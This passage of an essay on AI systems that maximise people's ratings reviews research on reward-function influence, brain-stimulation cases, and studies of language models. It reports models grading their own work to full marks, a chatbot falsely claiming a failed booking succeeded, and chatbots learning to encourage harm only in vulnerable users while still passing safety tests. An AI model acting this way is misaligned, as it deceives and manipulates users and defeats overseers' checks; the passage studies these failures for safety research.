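*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the problem a mathematical form. It starts with the example of Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction might find that soothing her worries about health works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice would then be truly satisfied with an outcome that might have horrified her at the start.

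The usual model of an AI's decisions is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of the states the world can be in, the actions the AI can take, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward function that scores each step. The AI looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that gives the highest expected total reward. The reward function never changes, so the model does not represent Alice's change of mind.

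The Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, or DR-MDP, makes room for it. It has five parts, ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R⟩:

- S is the set of states of the world.
- Θ is the set of "cognitive states" the person can be in. A cognitive state θ includes anything that affects how she evaluates events, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions.
- A is the set of actions open to the AI.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that, if the AI takes action a when the world is in state s and the person in state θ, the world moves to s′ and the person to θ′.
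- R(θ; s, a, s′) is the value that a person in state θ gives to that step in the world.

The transition function T covers the person as well as the world, so a single action can deliver a burger and change what Alice thinks of burgers. The reward function R lets two versions of Alice disagree about the same burger. It also lets one version of her evaluate things that happen while she is in another state, as people do when they say how they would want to be treated if they went mad.

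Carroll and colleagues define R as whatever the best available technique for learning preferences would infer from the person in her current state. In practice, hunger, biases and false beliefs also affect what such techniques infer. This weakens the protection against deception. If Ruta believes that her daughter passed, the technique may infer that she valued Saturday evening highly, and the AI would then gain from the lie. A designer could instead score each step as the person would if she had correct beliefs. That requires separating her preferences from her beliefs, and Carroll and colleagues expect that separating preferences from everything else that affects people's evaluations will be very difficult.

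The model doesn't settle which version of a person should do the scoring. One possibility is real-time evaluation, in which the person scores each step as she is at that step. If H is the horizon, the number of steps that the AI takes into account, then

Real-time score = sum of R(θ(t); s(t), a(t), s(t+1)) for t = 0, 1, …, H − 1

where s(t), a(t) and θ(t) are the state of the world, the AI's action and the person's cognitive state at step t. Dolores's judge works in much this way, since it asks each predicted self for a rating at the time. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning do too, because the reward for each recommendation is usually a click or something similar from the user as she is at that moment.

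Another possibility is final evaluation, in which the person at the end scores everything that led up to it:

Final score = sum of R(θ(H); s(t), a(t), s(t+1)) for t = 0, 1, …, H − 1

The only difference is that θ(H) replaces θ(t). The case for it is that people often understand their lives better in retrospect. The trouble is that the earlier selves have no say at all, so the AI needs to win over only the last one. (A designer could also score every step by the person's initial preferences, which has problems of its own.)

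The formulas differ only in whose opinion counts, and a better algorithm can't settle which one to use. Carroll and colleagues prove that once a designer has chosen one, any DR-MDP can be rewritten as an ordinary MDP whose states include the history so far.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Their main example has one state of the world and two versions of a man called Bob, his original self and a conspiracy theorist. At each step the AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows them, he is a conspiracy theorist at the next step, and if it does nothing, he is his original self.

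The original Bob gives a step +10 if the AI does nothing and −100 if it shows him conspiracy theories. Once he has become a conspiracy theorist, he gives a step −100 if the AI does nothing and +100 if it shows him more. So the AI scores −100 the first time it shows him conspiracy theories, because the original Bob judges that step, and +100 each time after that, because by then Bob is a conspiracy theorist.

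| Steps | Do nothing throughout (either evaluation) | Influence at every step, real-time | Influence at every step, final |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 | 100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 | 200 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 | 300 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 | 1,000 |

Under real-time evaluation, leaving Bob alone scores higher over one or two steps. From the third step onwards, influencing him scores higher, and the gap grows by 90 points with each further step. Under final evaluation, influencing him scores higher even over a single step, because Bob scores the act after it has changed his preferences, and he then gives it +100.

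The original Bob would give the three steps of influence a total of −300, because he doesn't want to see conspiracy theories even if he became a conspiracy theorist. The converted Bob would give −300 to three steps of doing nothing, including steps in which he had gone back to being his original self. Carroll and colleagues call a DR-MDP "normatively ambiguous" when, as here, no single policy is best by the standards of every version of the person the AI could bring about.

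An example in the paper's appendix makes it harder to justify building an AI that sides with a person's original preferences, as most readers will in Bob's case. Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on the couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, but she doesn't want it to. Once she has exercised, she feels energetic and wants the AI to nudge her, even at times when she will be tired and won't want it to. Her scores are the same as Bob's. The tired Diana gives nudging −100 and doing nothing +10, while the energetic Diana gives nudging +100 and doing nothing −100.

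Many people who would protect Bob from the AI would also want the AI to get Diana off the couch. The two cases can't be told apart by their numbers, so no general formula that uses only the numbers can treat them differently. It is also not at all obvious that the trainer is right, because Diana may be tired for a reason and may want some peace.

The influence in both examples is direct, but Carroll and colleagues also describe a situation closer to Elster's fox. In a version of the cooking game Overcooked, a robot and a human player make soup together. The player gets points for finished dishes, plus a little enjoyment from the jobs she likes. At first she enjoys only delivering plates. Each dish needs three onions but only one plate, so a player who enjoyed delivering onions would have three enjoyable moments per dish instead of one. Doing a job makes her like it more. Each onion she delivers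 moves her preference half the remaining distance toward enjoying only onions, so three in a row take her seven-eighths of the way.

A robot that maximised her real-time score would have an incentive to stand in front of the plates until she gave up and fetched onions. It would take away what she likes and let her get used to the alternative, without arguing with her or deceiving her. She would end up enjoying the game more than if the robot had not interfered. The same incentive exists under final evaluation.

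### Are Bob's numbers fair?

Carroll and colleagues invented Bob's numbers, choosing answers that seemed plausible for a person in each state. A defender of real-time evaluation could reply that if the numbers are right, the AI should convert Bob, because one bad step followed by nine excellent ones is a good trade. People accept similar trades when they go to the dentist.

The reply depends on two assumptions that philosophers dispute, namely that we can add up the value of a life step by step and that +100 from one Bob means the same as +100 from the other. The dentist's patient is also the same judge throughout, and expects to be glad afterwards. The original Bob expects to be glad afterwards too, but he objects to becoming someone who would be glad.

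Perhaps the original Bob should have given a lower number. Over ten steps, the conversion is worthwhile unless he scores it below −800, so if he objects strongly enough, he could say −900. But Carroll and colleagues point out that this amounts to strategic voting, and the converted Bob can do it too. If he doubles his own scores to +200, the original Bob has to go below −1,700 to prevent the conversion. Both could keep exaggerating indefinitely, and the numbers would soon have little to do with how much either of them cared.

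### Why a longer horizon can favour influence

Changing Bob's payoffs affects when influence starts to score higher than doing nothing, but a small advantage per step is enough. Suppose the first act of influence still loses 100 points, but the converted Bob gives each further step only +11, one point more than the original Bob gives to peace and quiet. After H steps, constant influence totals 11H − 111 and doing nothing totals 10H. Constant influence is behind for 110 steps, level at 111, and ahead from step 112 onwards.

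Theorem 1 generalizes this to a class of cases that Carroll and colleagues call 2-reward DR-MDPs. The model must be finite, and each action must have only one possible outcome in a given state. The person has exactly two cognitive states, an original one, N, and a changed one, C. The person moves from N to C only if the AI takes a particular influencing action in a particular state of the world that it can reach, and the person cannot move back.

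The theorem compares long-run averages. Write r̄(π, s, θ) for the average real-time score per step when the AI follows policy π for ever, starting with the world in state s and the person in state θ:

r̄(π, s, θ) = limit, as h → ∞, of (1/h) × (real-time score over the first h steps)

Let s₀ be the starting state of the world and s′ the state immediately after the influencing action. Suppose that for some policy π and some fixed positive margin ε,

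r̄(π, s′, C) − max r̄(π₀, s₀, N) > ε

where the maximum is over all policies π₀ that never change the person. Then, for a sufficiently long horizon H, every policy that maximises the real-time score changes her. In words, if the changed person can be even slightly more satisfied per step in the long run than the original person could ever be, an AI that plans far enough ahead will change her.

The reasoning is the same as with Bob. The AI loses a fixed number of points by reaching the right state and taking the influencing action, however far ahead it plans. It gains the advantage again at every later step, so over enough steps the total gain exceeds any fixed loss. How much the original person minds affects only how many steps this takes.

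The theorem doesn't cover Bob's case, because he goes back to normal when the AI does nothing. If the conversion were permanent, the long-run averages would be 100 and 10 and the theorem would apply. As the table shows, the AI still does better by influencing Bob in the original example, so the theorem's conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

The advantage does have to last. Carroll and colleagues describe a case where leaving a person alone earns 1 point per step. Influencing her costs 10 points in each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by a point each step and eventually going below zero. The AI has to choose one course at the start and stick to it. Leaving her alone is better for horizons of up to five steps, and influencing her is better for six to fifteen. At sixteen steps, influencing her earns 15 points in total and leaving her alone earns 16. Influence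 in this case is like the heroin in Dolores's example, which a judge rejects once it looks far enough ahead, whereas Theorem 1 concerns the drug whose benefits don't decline.

A short horizon also keeps an AI from learning slower forms of influence. If changing someone's preferences takes ten steps, an AI trained on five-step episodes will never learn to do it. But a short horizon doesn't prevent influence that takes only one step. A misleading headline gets a click now and leaves the reader disillusioned with the site later, so a recommender that counts only the next click will choose it. Carroll and colleagues report that avoiding such clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. They also warn that a horizon long enough for a system to learn to avoid clickbait may be long enough for it to learn how to make users addicted.

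## Evidence from patients and from chatbots trained on user approval

Parfit's addictive drug and Carroll and colleagues' numbers for Bob are hypothetical. Evidence also comes from patients with brain electrodes, whose doctors asked them how they felt as the current changed, and from chatbots that researchers trained on user approval. None of these studies involves an AI wireheading a person, so each tests only part of the argument.

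### A rating that followed the voltage

In deep brain stimulation, surgeons implant electrodes in the brain and connect them to a battery under the skin. Doctors use it for Parkinson's disease and have tried it for severe depression and obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). They can adjust the current while the patient is awake and talking, so they can ask the same person the same question at several settings.

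Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?*, taken from the science writer Lone Frank's 2018 book, describes a 33-year-old German man with severe OCD and anxiety. Electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, a central part of the brain's reward system, had eased his symptoms. When he came in for a new battery, the neurologist Matthis Synofzik tried settings from 1 to 5 volts and asked him to rate his well-being and his anxiety from 1 to 10 at each one.

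| Voltage | Happiness | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 2 | 8 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | roughly normal | roughly normal |
| 4 | 10 | none |
| 5 | "fantastic but a bit too much" | 7 |

At 4 volts the man smiled broadly and compared the feeling to being high on drugs. At 5 volts the ecstasy was almost out of control. He and Synofzik settled on 3 volts, which would also make the $5,000 battery last longer.

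The patient's rating rose from 2 to 10 as the voltage went from 1 to 4, though nothing in his life at home had changed. An AI told to maximise that rating could have found the setting with the highest rating as Synofzik did, by trying each voltage and asking the patient to rate it.

But part of the rise doesn't count as wireheading, because the man was ill and the treatment is meant to bring an ill person's mood up to normal. The step from 3 volts to 4 is harder to count as treatment, because his mood and anxiety were already close to normal and the extra volt added only a feeling.

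These results come from one patient on one day, and Synofzik asked how he felt, not how satisfied he was with his life. They show that current from the implant can change mood, but not how much that change would have affected his rating of his life. If he knew that his doctor was adjusting the implant, he may also have reported feeling better because he expected to.

Another of Frank's cases makes expectation a less likely explanation. In 2003 the neurologist Helen Mayberg and the surgeon Andres Lozano operated on a former nurse with severe depression, and told her that they had no particular expectations. At the lowest contact on the electrode, 9 volts did nothing. At the next contact, half a millimetre higher, 6 volts made her ask whether they were doing something to her. She felt a sudden calm, which vanished when the current stopped. If expectation had caused the calm, she should have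 felt it at the first contact, where the voltage was higher.

*Elevated Mood Induced by Subthalamic Nucleus Deep Brain Stimulation*, a video-recorded case report, describes a patient whose reported mood changed with the settings of his brain stimulator. At first he scored 51 on a questionnaire where higher scores mean a worse mood. His score fell to 43 with stronger stimulation on the right side of his brain, then to −4 with added stimulation on the left. It rose to 46 when he was returned to his original settings.

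While his mood score was at its best, the patient felt ecstatic, paced about the room, squatted in a corner, grabbed an examiner by the leg and swung his arms as though conducting an orchestra. A judge that read only the questionnaire would have concluded that he was at his best that afternoon.

Asking a second question would not have helped much, since the patient also rated his excitement and that rating rose only from 2 or 3 out of 10 to 5. His behaviour was a much clearer warning sign than either answer, but an AI that could choose the stimulation might look for a setting that made people ecstatic while leaving them outwardly calm.

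### Patients who asked for more

The day after the voltage test, the German patient asked Synofzik to turn the current up after all, because he felt he needed to be a "little happier" in the coming weeks. Synofzik refused and told him that a person should leave room for moods to swing naturally in both directions. The man gave in and went home at 3 volts. He later stopped coming to his check-ups.

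Synofzik and two colleagues later wrote that patients don't decide how to calibrate a heart pacemaker either. Frank answers in Nautilus that few people understand how to regulate a heartbeat, but everyone is an expert on their own disposition. She has a point, and it makes this case harder than the drug in Ruta's tea. The man had tried 4 volts, and he asked for more current when his mood was about normal. A rule that blocked only the changes people object to would have allowed the increase.

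The three doctors did not think raising someone's happiness this way was necessarily unethical. They objected that nobody had shown it to be good for the patient, and that it was expensive. Frank put the combined cost of the system and the operation at $70,000 to $120,000. Better evidence and cheaper electrodes could remove both objections.

Frank also describes a woman who controlled her own current, from a 1986 case history in the journal *Pain*. Surgeons had placed an electrode in her thalamus to relieve chronic pain and given her a device to operate it. She found the stimulation erotic, turned it up almost to full power and pressed the button repeatedly. Over two years she lost interest in her husband and children, neglected to wash, and sometimes spent whole days stimulating herself. She kept going even when it disturbed her heart rhythm, and adjusting the current wore an open sore into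 her finger. Her family finally pushed her to get help.

The woman's behaviour looks a lot like that of Olds's rats, and it raises the same question about wanting and liking. Frank reports that the stimulation felt good, but a person can crave something long after it has stopped being worth having. We can't tell from her behaviour how she would have rated her life. She might have rated it 10 while pressing the button and 2 an hour later.

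Most patients in these accounts acted less dramatically. *Effects of Deep Brain Stimulation on the Lived Experience of Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Patients* draws on interviews with 18 people. Seven had hypomanic phases, periods of unusually high mood and energy, which lasted about two days and usually followed an increase in voltage. Most of the seven enjoyed the phases and wished they had lasted longer, but two found them a bit "too much".

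Nine of the 18 patients also mentioned memory problems, and six had trouble finding words. So stimulation did not stop patients from noticing what was wrong and telling an interviewer, at least at ordinary settings.

Electrical stimulation of the reward system does not always produce euphoria. The psychiatrist Thomas Schläpfer told Frank that he had never seen hypomania in patients whose medial forebrain bundle his group stimulated. Too much current there made them tingle, as if they had drunk too much coffee. One of Mayberg's patients, who had once had a drinking problem, went home and waited to feel intoxicated, but never did.

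Medicine has nothing that resembles Ruta's drug without decline. An implant's effect depends on where the electrode sits, and raising the voltage one volt too far brought back the anxiety of Synofzik's patient. These failures are reassuring about today's implants but less so about an optimiser, which can try many sites and settings and keep one that works.

### Models that grade their own work

Synofzik could find the voltage with the highest rating and then decline to use it. A system in training will not reject the highest-rated option unless its designers build in that restraint. Researchers can test this safely by letting a machine raise its own score.

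Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, ran an experiment of this kind. A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text how to produce more, and chatbots are language models with further training in conversation. Africa and Ting took two small ones, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and trained them on three tasks: deciding whether a film review was positive, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. They compared three arrangements:

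- In Control, the reward was an external score for the answer.
- In Honest, the model also graded its own answer from 0 to 1, but the reward was still the external score.
- In Selfgrade, the model's own grade was the reward.

They first proved that in a situation like Selfgrade, giving full marks every time is the best policy. Suppose that the model can always obtain a reward of 1, and that honest work earns at most r per step, where r is less than 1. A reward one step later counts for γ times as much as a reward now, where γ is at least 0 and less than 1. Taking full marks at every step is then worth

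1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ)

Working honestly for one step and then doing whatever pays best is worth at most

r + γ/(1 − γ)

Subtracting the second from the first leaves 1 − r, which is positive. For example, if honest work earns 0.7, the model loses at least 0.3 with each honest step, however much it values the future.

The proof is short because its assumptions already contain most of the conclusion. A model that writes its own grade can always write a 1. An AI that depends on Ruta's rating is in the same position only if it can always make her say "ten", which is why the drug without decline matters so much to the argument.

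In the experiment, the Selfgrade version of Llama, which graded itself, soon earned a reward of about 0.95 for its summaries, while their accuracy was about 0.05. In Control, reward and accuracy were both about 0.20.

Some of the inflation was ordinary overconfidence. On summaries, the average grade exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 in Selfgrade and by about 0.55 in Honest, where inflating the grade earned nothing. Only the remaining 0.37 or so is associated with control over the reward. The accuracy measure, ROUGE, is also rather harsh. It measures how many words a summary shares with a reference version, so a good summary in different words can score badly. But all three arrangements used ROUGE, so it can't explain the differences between them.

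The inflation was much smaller for film reviews, at about 0.20. Africa and Ting suspect that a vague task makes the guaranteed reward more attractive, because the model has less chance of earning a high score honestly. If they are right, this is a problem for judging human lives, since "How satisfied are you with your life?" has no answer key.

Mistral still got about 75% of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades. A designer who checked only its arithmetic might have thought the training was going well.

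The experiment covers only two small models and three tasks, and the AI in it wireheads itself rather than a person. Africa and Ting's remedy is to separate the grader from whatever it grades. An AI that people rate may still be able to influence their answers, even though it seems to meet this condition already because it can't write those answers itself.

### The two per cent

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chatbot already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and gave the chatbot's replies a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Over several rounds, the researchers trained the chatbot to make replies like the approved ones more likely and replies like the rejected ones less likely.

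In one setting, users told the chatbot that they badly wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and approved of replies that supported them. The chatbot learned to encourage them and even to offer practical advice. In another setting, users asked political questions, and the chatbot learned to agree with their views, however extreme.

A third setting involved deception. Users asked the chatbot to book a trip, but its booking tool failed and they could not see the error. They tended to give a thumbs down when the chatbot told them about the failure. The chatbot learned to say that it had made the booking, or to ask whether the user really wanted to go to New York in that weather.

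The setting closest to wireheading involved users who were unsure whether to try something like smoking. The researchers arranged for those who tried it to have a good experience, which could make them rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more of its users tried the activity. It raised its ratings by getting people to do something that improved their mood, much as an AI might use heroin if it asked people only about next year. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this setting is unrealistic.

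Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training, although the chatbot had begun with almost none in most settings. Every simulated user in these runs rewarded the harmful behaviour, which is a strong assumption about people asking for help, so the researchers repeated the first setting with a mixed population. Even when only 2% of users would reward harmful encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise and encourage them, while giving everyone else sensible advice.

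A hypothetical example shows why such a small minority is enough. Suppose 20 of a chatbot's 1,000 users are easy to lead astray. If it gives everyone sensible advice, it gets a thumbs up from 784 of the other 980 users and 8 of the 20, for a total of 792. If it encourages everyone, it gets a thumbs up from all 20 but only 196 of the others, for a total of 216. If it encourages only the 20 and gives the others sensible advice, it gets 804. That is only 12 more than it gets by giving everyone sensible advice, but training rewards even a small gain when approval doesn't fall elsewhere.

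It also makes the problem easy to miss. Someone who read 50 random conversations would have about a 36% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user. Williams and colleagues ran standard tests for toxic language and sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter people or agree with them too readily, and the manipulative chatbots often scored no worse than before training.

Their attempts to fix the problem were not very successful. Mixing examples of safe behaviour into the training hardly reduced the harm but improved the chatbot's results on safety tests, which is arguably worse than having no effect. Using another model to filter out bad conversations worked better, although in some settings the chatbot learned subtler manipulation instead.

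The vulnerable users were easier to spot than real ones would be, because Williams and colleagues had a language model write hints into their backgrounds that they were gullible or relied too much on the chatbot. They also decided in advance which replies the users would like. The study therefore shows what training does if a few people reward harmful replies, but not how many people would reward them. Llama-3-8B is also small and old by now, and a newer model might be less affected by this training or learn cleverer ways to manipulate people.

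### What real users approve of

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million real conversations with the chatbot Claude from a week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude, when they wrote the paper. Another Claude model read the conversations so the researchers could look for patterns without opening users' chats.

The researchers looked for disempowerment, by which they mean a person's beliefs becoming false, or their judgements or actions departing from their own values. A transcript usually can't show whether that happened, so they mainly rated the potential for it as none, mild, moderate or severe. About 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) carried a severe risk of distorting someone's view of reality, for example because the chatbot confirmed a delusion. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had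 moderate or severe potential for some kind of disempowerment, a higher rate than for most topics.

Sharma and colleagues studied more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, whether the risk was to beliefs, judgements or actions.

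They then looked at conversations with signs that harm had actually occurred. Approval was still above average when a user seemed to have adopted a false belief, but far below average when a user seemed to have judged or acted against their own values. Some people immediately regretted sending a message the chatbot had written for them, and one theme of their complaints was that the message "wasn't me".

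The low approval for regretted actions is partly a result of the method, because regret was one of the signs the classifier looked for, and people who regret following a chatbot's advice rarely give it a thumbs up. The high approval for false beliefs is more informative. Most people who had come to believe in, say, a plot against them expressed no regret and were content with something untrue, as Ruta was on the evening of her daughter's phone call.

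People may have liked these conversations for other reasons, such as sympathy or good writing, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful reply. The classifier also came within one level of a human rater more than 95% of the time, but that is a loose measure of accuracy on a four-level scale, because a classifier that always answered "mild" would be within one level whenever the human chose "none", "mild" or "moderate".

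Users' approval also does not necessarily become the AI's goal. Developers often train a preference model to predict which replies people prefer, then use its scores as the reward. Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's preference models on 360 artificial prompts that invited disempowering answers. They generated 32 replies to each prompt and had the model pick among them. It chose disempowering replies about as often as chance would. The model had not learned the preference for such replies that users' thumbs ratings suggest, but it did nothing to discourage them.

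Researchers have to control who receives flattery to find out whether the flattery itself earns users' approval. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this in three experiments with 2,405 people, reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They had already compared 11 leading models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. On Reddit posts whose readers had agreed that the writer was in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

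In the most realistic experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed what they had done or disapproved of it. After eight turns, people whose actions were endorsed rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than the others did, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

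In all three experiments, people rated flattering replies 9 to 15% higher in quality, and flattery made them more likely to say they would come back with similar questions, by 13% in two of the experiments. Some participants described the flattering version as "objective" or "fair".

In another experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some readers that a reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. Those told it came from an AI trusted it less, but its flattery affected their judgement just as much.

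The study compared a flattering chatbot with a critical one, without a neutral one, so part of the gap may come from criticism making people doubt themselves. Cheng and colleagues did try neutral replies, but readers often took them as agreement. Also, nobody independently judged who was right in the real-life conflicts. Some participants may have been right when the chatbot told them so, in which case the flattery didn't harm their judgement.

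They warn of a loop in which people rate flattery highly, developers train on the ratings, and the models flatter more. They think this has probably already happened, and cite a 2025 BBC report on the withdrawal of a "dangerously" sycophantic ChatGPT update.

### How near flattery comes to wireheading

Flattery is a mild form of wireheading because it makes the user feel better about her problem, and so rate the AI more highly, without solving it. The same incentive would lead a satisfaction-maximising AI to drug Ruta. Agreeing with her about a quarrel takes one sentence, while helping her mend it might take weeks and a good deal of criticism.

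A chatbot has far less power over a person than brain stimulation does. Three extra volts raised the happiness rating of Synofzik's patient from 2 to 10, while flattery raised people's ratings of a chatbot's replies by about a tenth. People can also ignore a chatbot or ask a friend. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted an AI's moral advice when its justification was bad. But it also cites work by Luettgau and colleagues in which people talked with an AI for 20 minutes and later reported following its advice on health, careers and relationships.

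The people who followed the advice did not report noticeably better lives. Sharma and colleagues report that neither the Luettgau study nor another controlled trial found any clear long-term benefit to well-being. A thumbs up rates a conversation, and flattery can raise that rating without changing how satisfied the person is with her life. Dolores's judge relies on reports of life satisfaction made years apart, so flattery might not raise its score at all. Raising that score would then take something stronger, and the voltage test suggests what that might be.

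A thumbs up is also a real-time evaluation, since it records the person's judgment at that moment. If she sends a message the chatbot drafted and regrets it the next morning, her rating may already be in the training data. Asking her again a week later would reveal that mistake, because a person who has been flattered can still regret what she did. It would not reveal the false beliefs that people kept and approved of, which are the chatbot cases that most resemble a wireheaded life.

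## Writing a test that scores wireheaded lives low

A person who is flattered, drugged or electrically stimulated can give an honest answer that misleads the judge. One response is to change the evaluation test, T, so that such an answer no longer earns a high score. A commenter on Dolores's post wrote that, for the judge to avoid wireheading, T must return a low score for the model of a wireheaded person. The commenter asked how to ensure this, but the proposal includes no way to do so.

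Dolores relied on a veto for the present self instead of trying to repair T. A good enough test would make the veto unnecessary, so the repairs are worth trying first.

### Patching the test

The simplest repair is a list of forbidden drugs and devices. Any future in which Ruta is on heroin or cocaine, or has an electrode in her brain, scores zero. The list covers every euphoric drug known today, but not drugs that haven't been invented yet.

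*Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on the AI alignment site Arbital, describes how this might continue. Programmers give an AI the goal of human happiness, notice it planning to hand out heroin, and deduct 100 points for doing so. The AI turns to cocaine. They ban a whole schedule of drugs, and it starts researching a new drug. They ban it from forcing any psychoactive drug on anyone, so it plans to build a separate machine to do it, then considers paying humans to do it, and then considers an advertising campaign to make people want heroin. Eventually it thinks of altering people's brains to produce huge amounts of their own opiates, which requires no drug.

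Wider bans can also block things that people need. The programmers in the story have to word one of their bans so that the AI doesn't try to close the better parts of psychiatric hospitals. A ban on electrodes would have deprived Synofzik's patient of the implant that eased his OCD.

The designer could instead measure more of Ruta's life. Suppose T averages her rating with scores for health, friendship and activity, all from 0 to 10. Her ordinary life might get 7.7, 7, 8 and 6, an average of 7.2. If the AI floods her brain with opiates and she lies in bed all day, she might get 10, 5, 0 and 0, an average of 3.8, well below her ordinary life's 7.2. This test would probably also have given a low score to the woman who spent two years pressing the button on her implant, since she neglected her family and her health.

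However, a euphoric person can still be active. *Wirehead Hedonism*, an essay that defends engineered pleasure, points out that even crude drugs acting on dopamine tend to increase exploration and willpower. So the AI looks for a change that leaves Ruta both blissful and energetic. If the friendship score counts visits, the AI also pays some pleasant people to visit her. She now scores 10, 7, 8 and 9, and her average of 8.5 is higher than in her ordinary life.

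Ruta doesn't know that her visitors are paid, and the old Ruta would have been mortified, so the next repair is to ask her for a rating as if she knew all the facts. When a commenter worried that racists would veto their less racist future selves, Dolores made a similar suggestion that the models could behave as though they had access to the AI's whole factual database, but thought this might be tricky to implement.

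Giving Ruta full information corrects for lies, including the one about the nursing exam, but not for changes in what she wants. If the AI alters her so that she no longer minds whether her friends are paid to be her friends, she can learn all about their salaries and still answer "ten".

The designer might also require Ruta to give reasons for her rating and have the judge check whether they are true. This would help guard against faked evidence. Africa and Ting mention a robotic gripper that learned to place itself between a camera and an object so that it seemed to be holding the object. A second camera would have exposed it. But the check wouldn't catch the altered Ruta, because she is telling the truth when she says that her roof is sound, that people visit her every day and that she feels wonderful.

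By now she is healthy, busy, well informed and truthful, but she would still give a 10 if her daughter died. A designer could have the judge predict her rating after bad news and mark the future down if it didn't fall. The smallest change that satisfies this rule is to raise her whole range. Her ratings used to vary between 3 and 8. Now they vary between 8 and 10, and she would give an 8 in the week of her daughter's funeral.

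It is no longer obvious that anything is wrong with Ruta's life. Some people are born with sunny temperaments, and many others would like one. But someone else might say that a mother who rates her life at 8 that week has lost something important. The repairs helped, because this Ruta is much better off than the one in bed. But the designer now needs to know whether her life is good, and adding measurements won't answer that.

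### Why a ban has neighbours

The AI kept finding a way past the rules because each rule banned one option but left the scoring unchanged. Heroin scored well because it made people say they were happy. Anything else that makes people say so will also score well, and the highest-scoring option left will probably closely resemble the one the designer just banned.

The ban therefore has to be nearly perfect. If a thousand of the changes the AI could make would wirehead Ruta, and the designer's rules catch 99% of them, ten remain. A thorough search can find those ten, just as it found the five drugged towns.

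Arbital gives three conditions for expecting this: the AI is searching for whatever best meets a criterion, the space of options is too complicated for anyone to describe all the neighbours of a banned option, and the designers lack an exact definition of what they value. Noughts and crosses fails the second condition, because a programmer who forbids the centre square can check that no other square is equivalent to it. Chess is too big to check, but it fails the third condition. A chess program has an exact definition of winning, so nobody has to ban bad moves one at a time. A human life is at least as complicated as chess, and there is no agreed definition of a good one.

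A patch can also seem to have worked because it does work for the options the AI can think of at the time. In Arbital's story, the programmers penalise persuading people to use drugs, and the AI goes back to helping landladies take out the garbage. The problem returns when the AI becomes intelligent enough to think of altering brains.

A commenter called Paul replied that nobody sensible would build a system to maximise something and then rule out the bad solutions with improvised penalties, because that looks "totally doomed". On this view, the story is a reason to abandon such designs rather than fix them. That seems right, but it doesn't much help Dolores, whose judge maximises an explicit score. People also patch real systems in roughly this way. When Williams and colleagues filtered bad conversations out of their chatbots' training, some of the chatbots learned subtler manipulation.

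Perhaps the AI could work out the general rule behind the patches. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* describes a cleaning robot that breaks a white vase. Its owner forbids breaking white vases, so it breaks a blue one, and then a red one. The post proposes giving the robot all these rules as examples so that it infers that it shouldn't break vases. With enough varied rules, such as not vacuuming the cat and not using bleach on paintings, it might even infer that it shouldn't imprison small children. Ruta's designer could likewise give the AI heroin, cocaine and electrodes as examples and hope it learns to avoid wireheading in general.

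A commenter on the post supported this hope. Neural networks often handle new examples well, apparently because training favours simple rules over lists of exceptions, and "don't break vases" is simpler than a rule about white ones. Another commenter replied that the simplest rule can be the wrong one. If people reward an AI by pressing a button, "get the button pressed" is very simple and fits every example. The post also says the AI might learn to manipulate the human, and its author later wrote that he no longer really agreed with it.

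Arbital recommends listing what the AI may do and forbidding everything else, so any new drug the AI invents is forbidden automatically. It is hard to decide how broad the permissions should be. "Mend her roof" is safe but not much help with anything else. A broader permission such as "treat her low spirits" would allow many of the things the list was meant to rule out.

### The missing account of a good life

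Another of Dolores's commenters thought the approach was circular. Without some extra rule, the judge would turn everyone into cards that claim to be happy, so the rule has to ensure that future people don't have bad preferences. But telling good preferences from bad ones was the problem Dolores had set out to avoid.

The same is true of T. To score every wireheaded life correctly, T must sort every life the AI could bring about into good and bad. A designer who could write that test would already have an account of a good life. The AI could apply that account directly and would need to ask Ruta only for facts about herself.

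Arbital compares this to the word "poisonous", a short word for a set of molecules so complicated that nobody could mark its boundary with a few examples. Adding "but not in a bad way" to the instruction "make her happy" would help only an AI that already understood everything people mean by "bad", and such an AI would hardly need the addition.

The objection can be overstated. A doctor can recognise a broken leg without a theory of health, and without a theory of the good life we can recognise that the patient announcing his happiness from a vegetative state is badly off. Such partial knowledge is useful if the AI considers only a few options, or if someone checks each plan before the AI carries it out. It isn't enough if the AI searches millions of futures unsupervised, because the AI then has to be right about cases that nobody has thought about.

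### A rating as evidence

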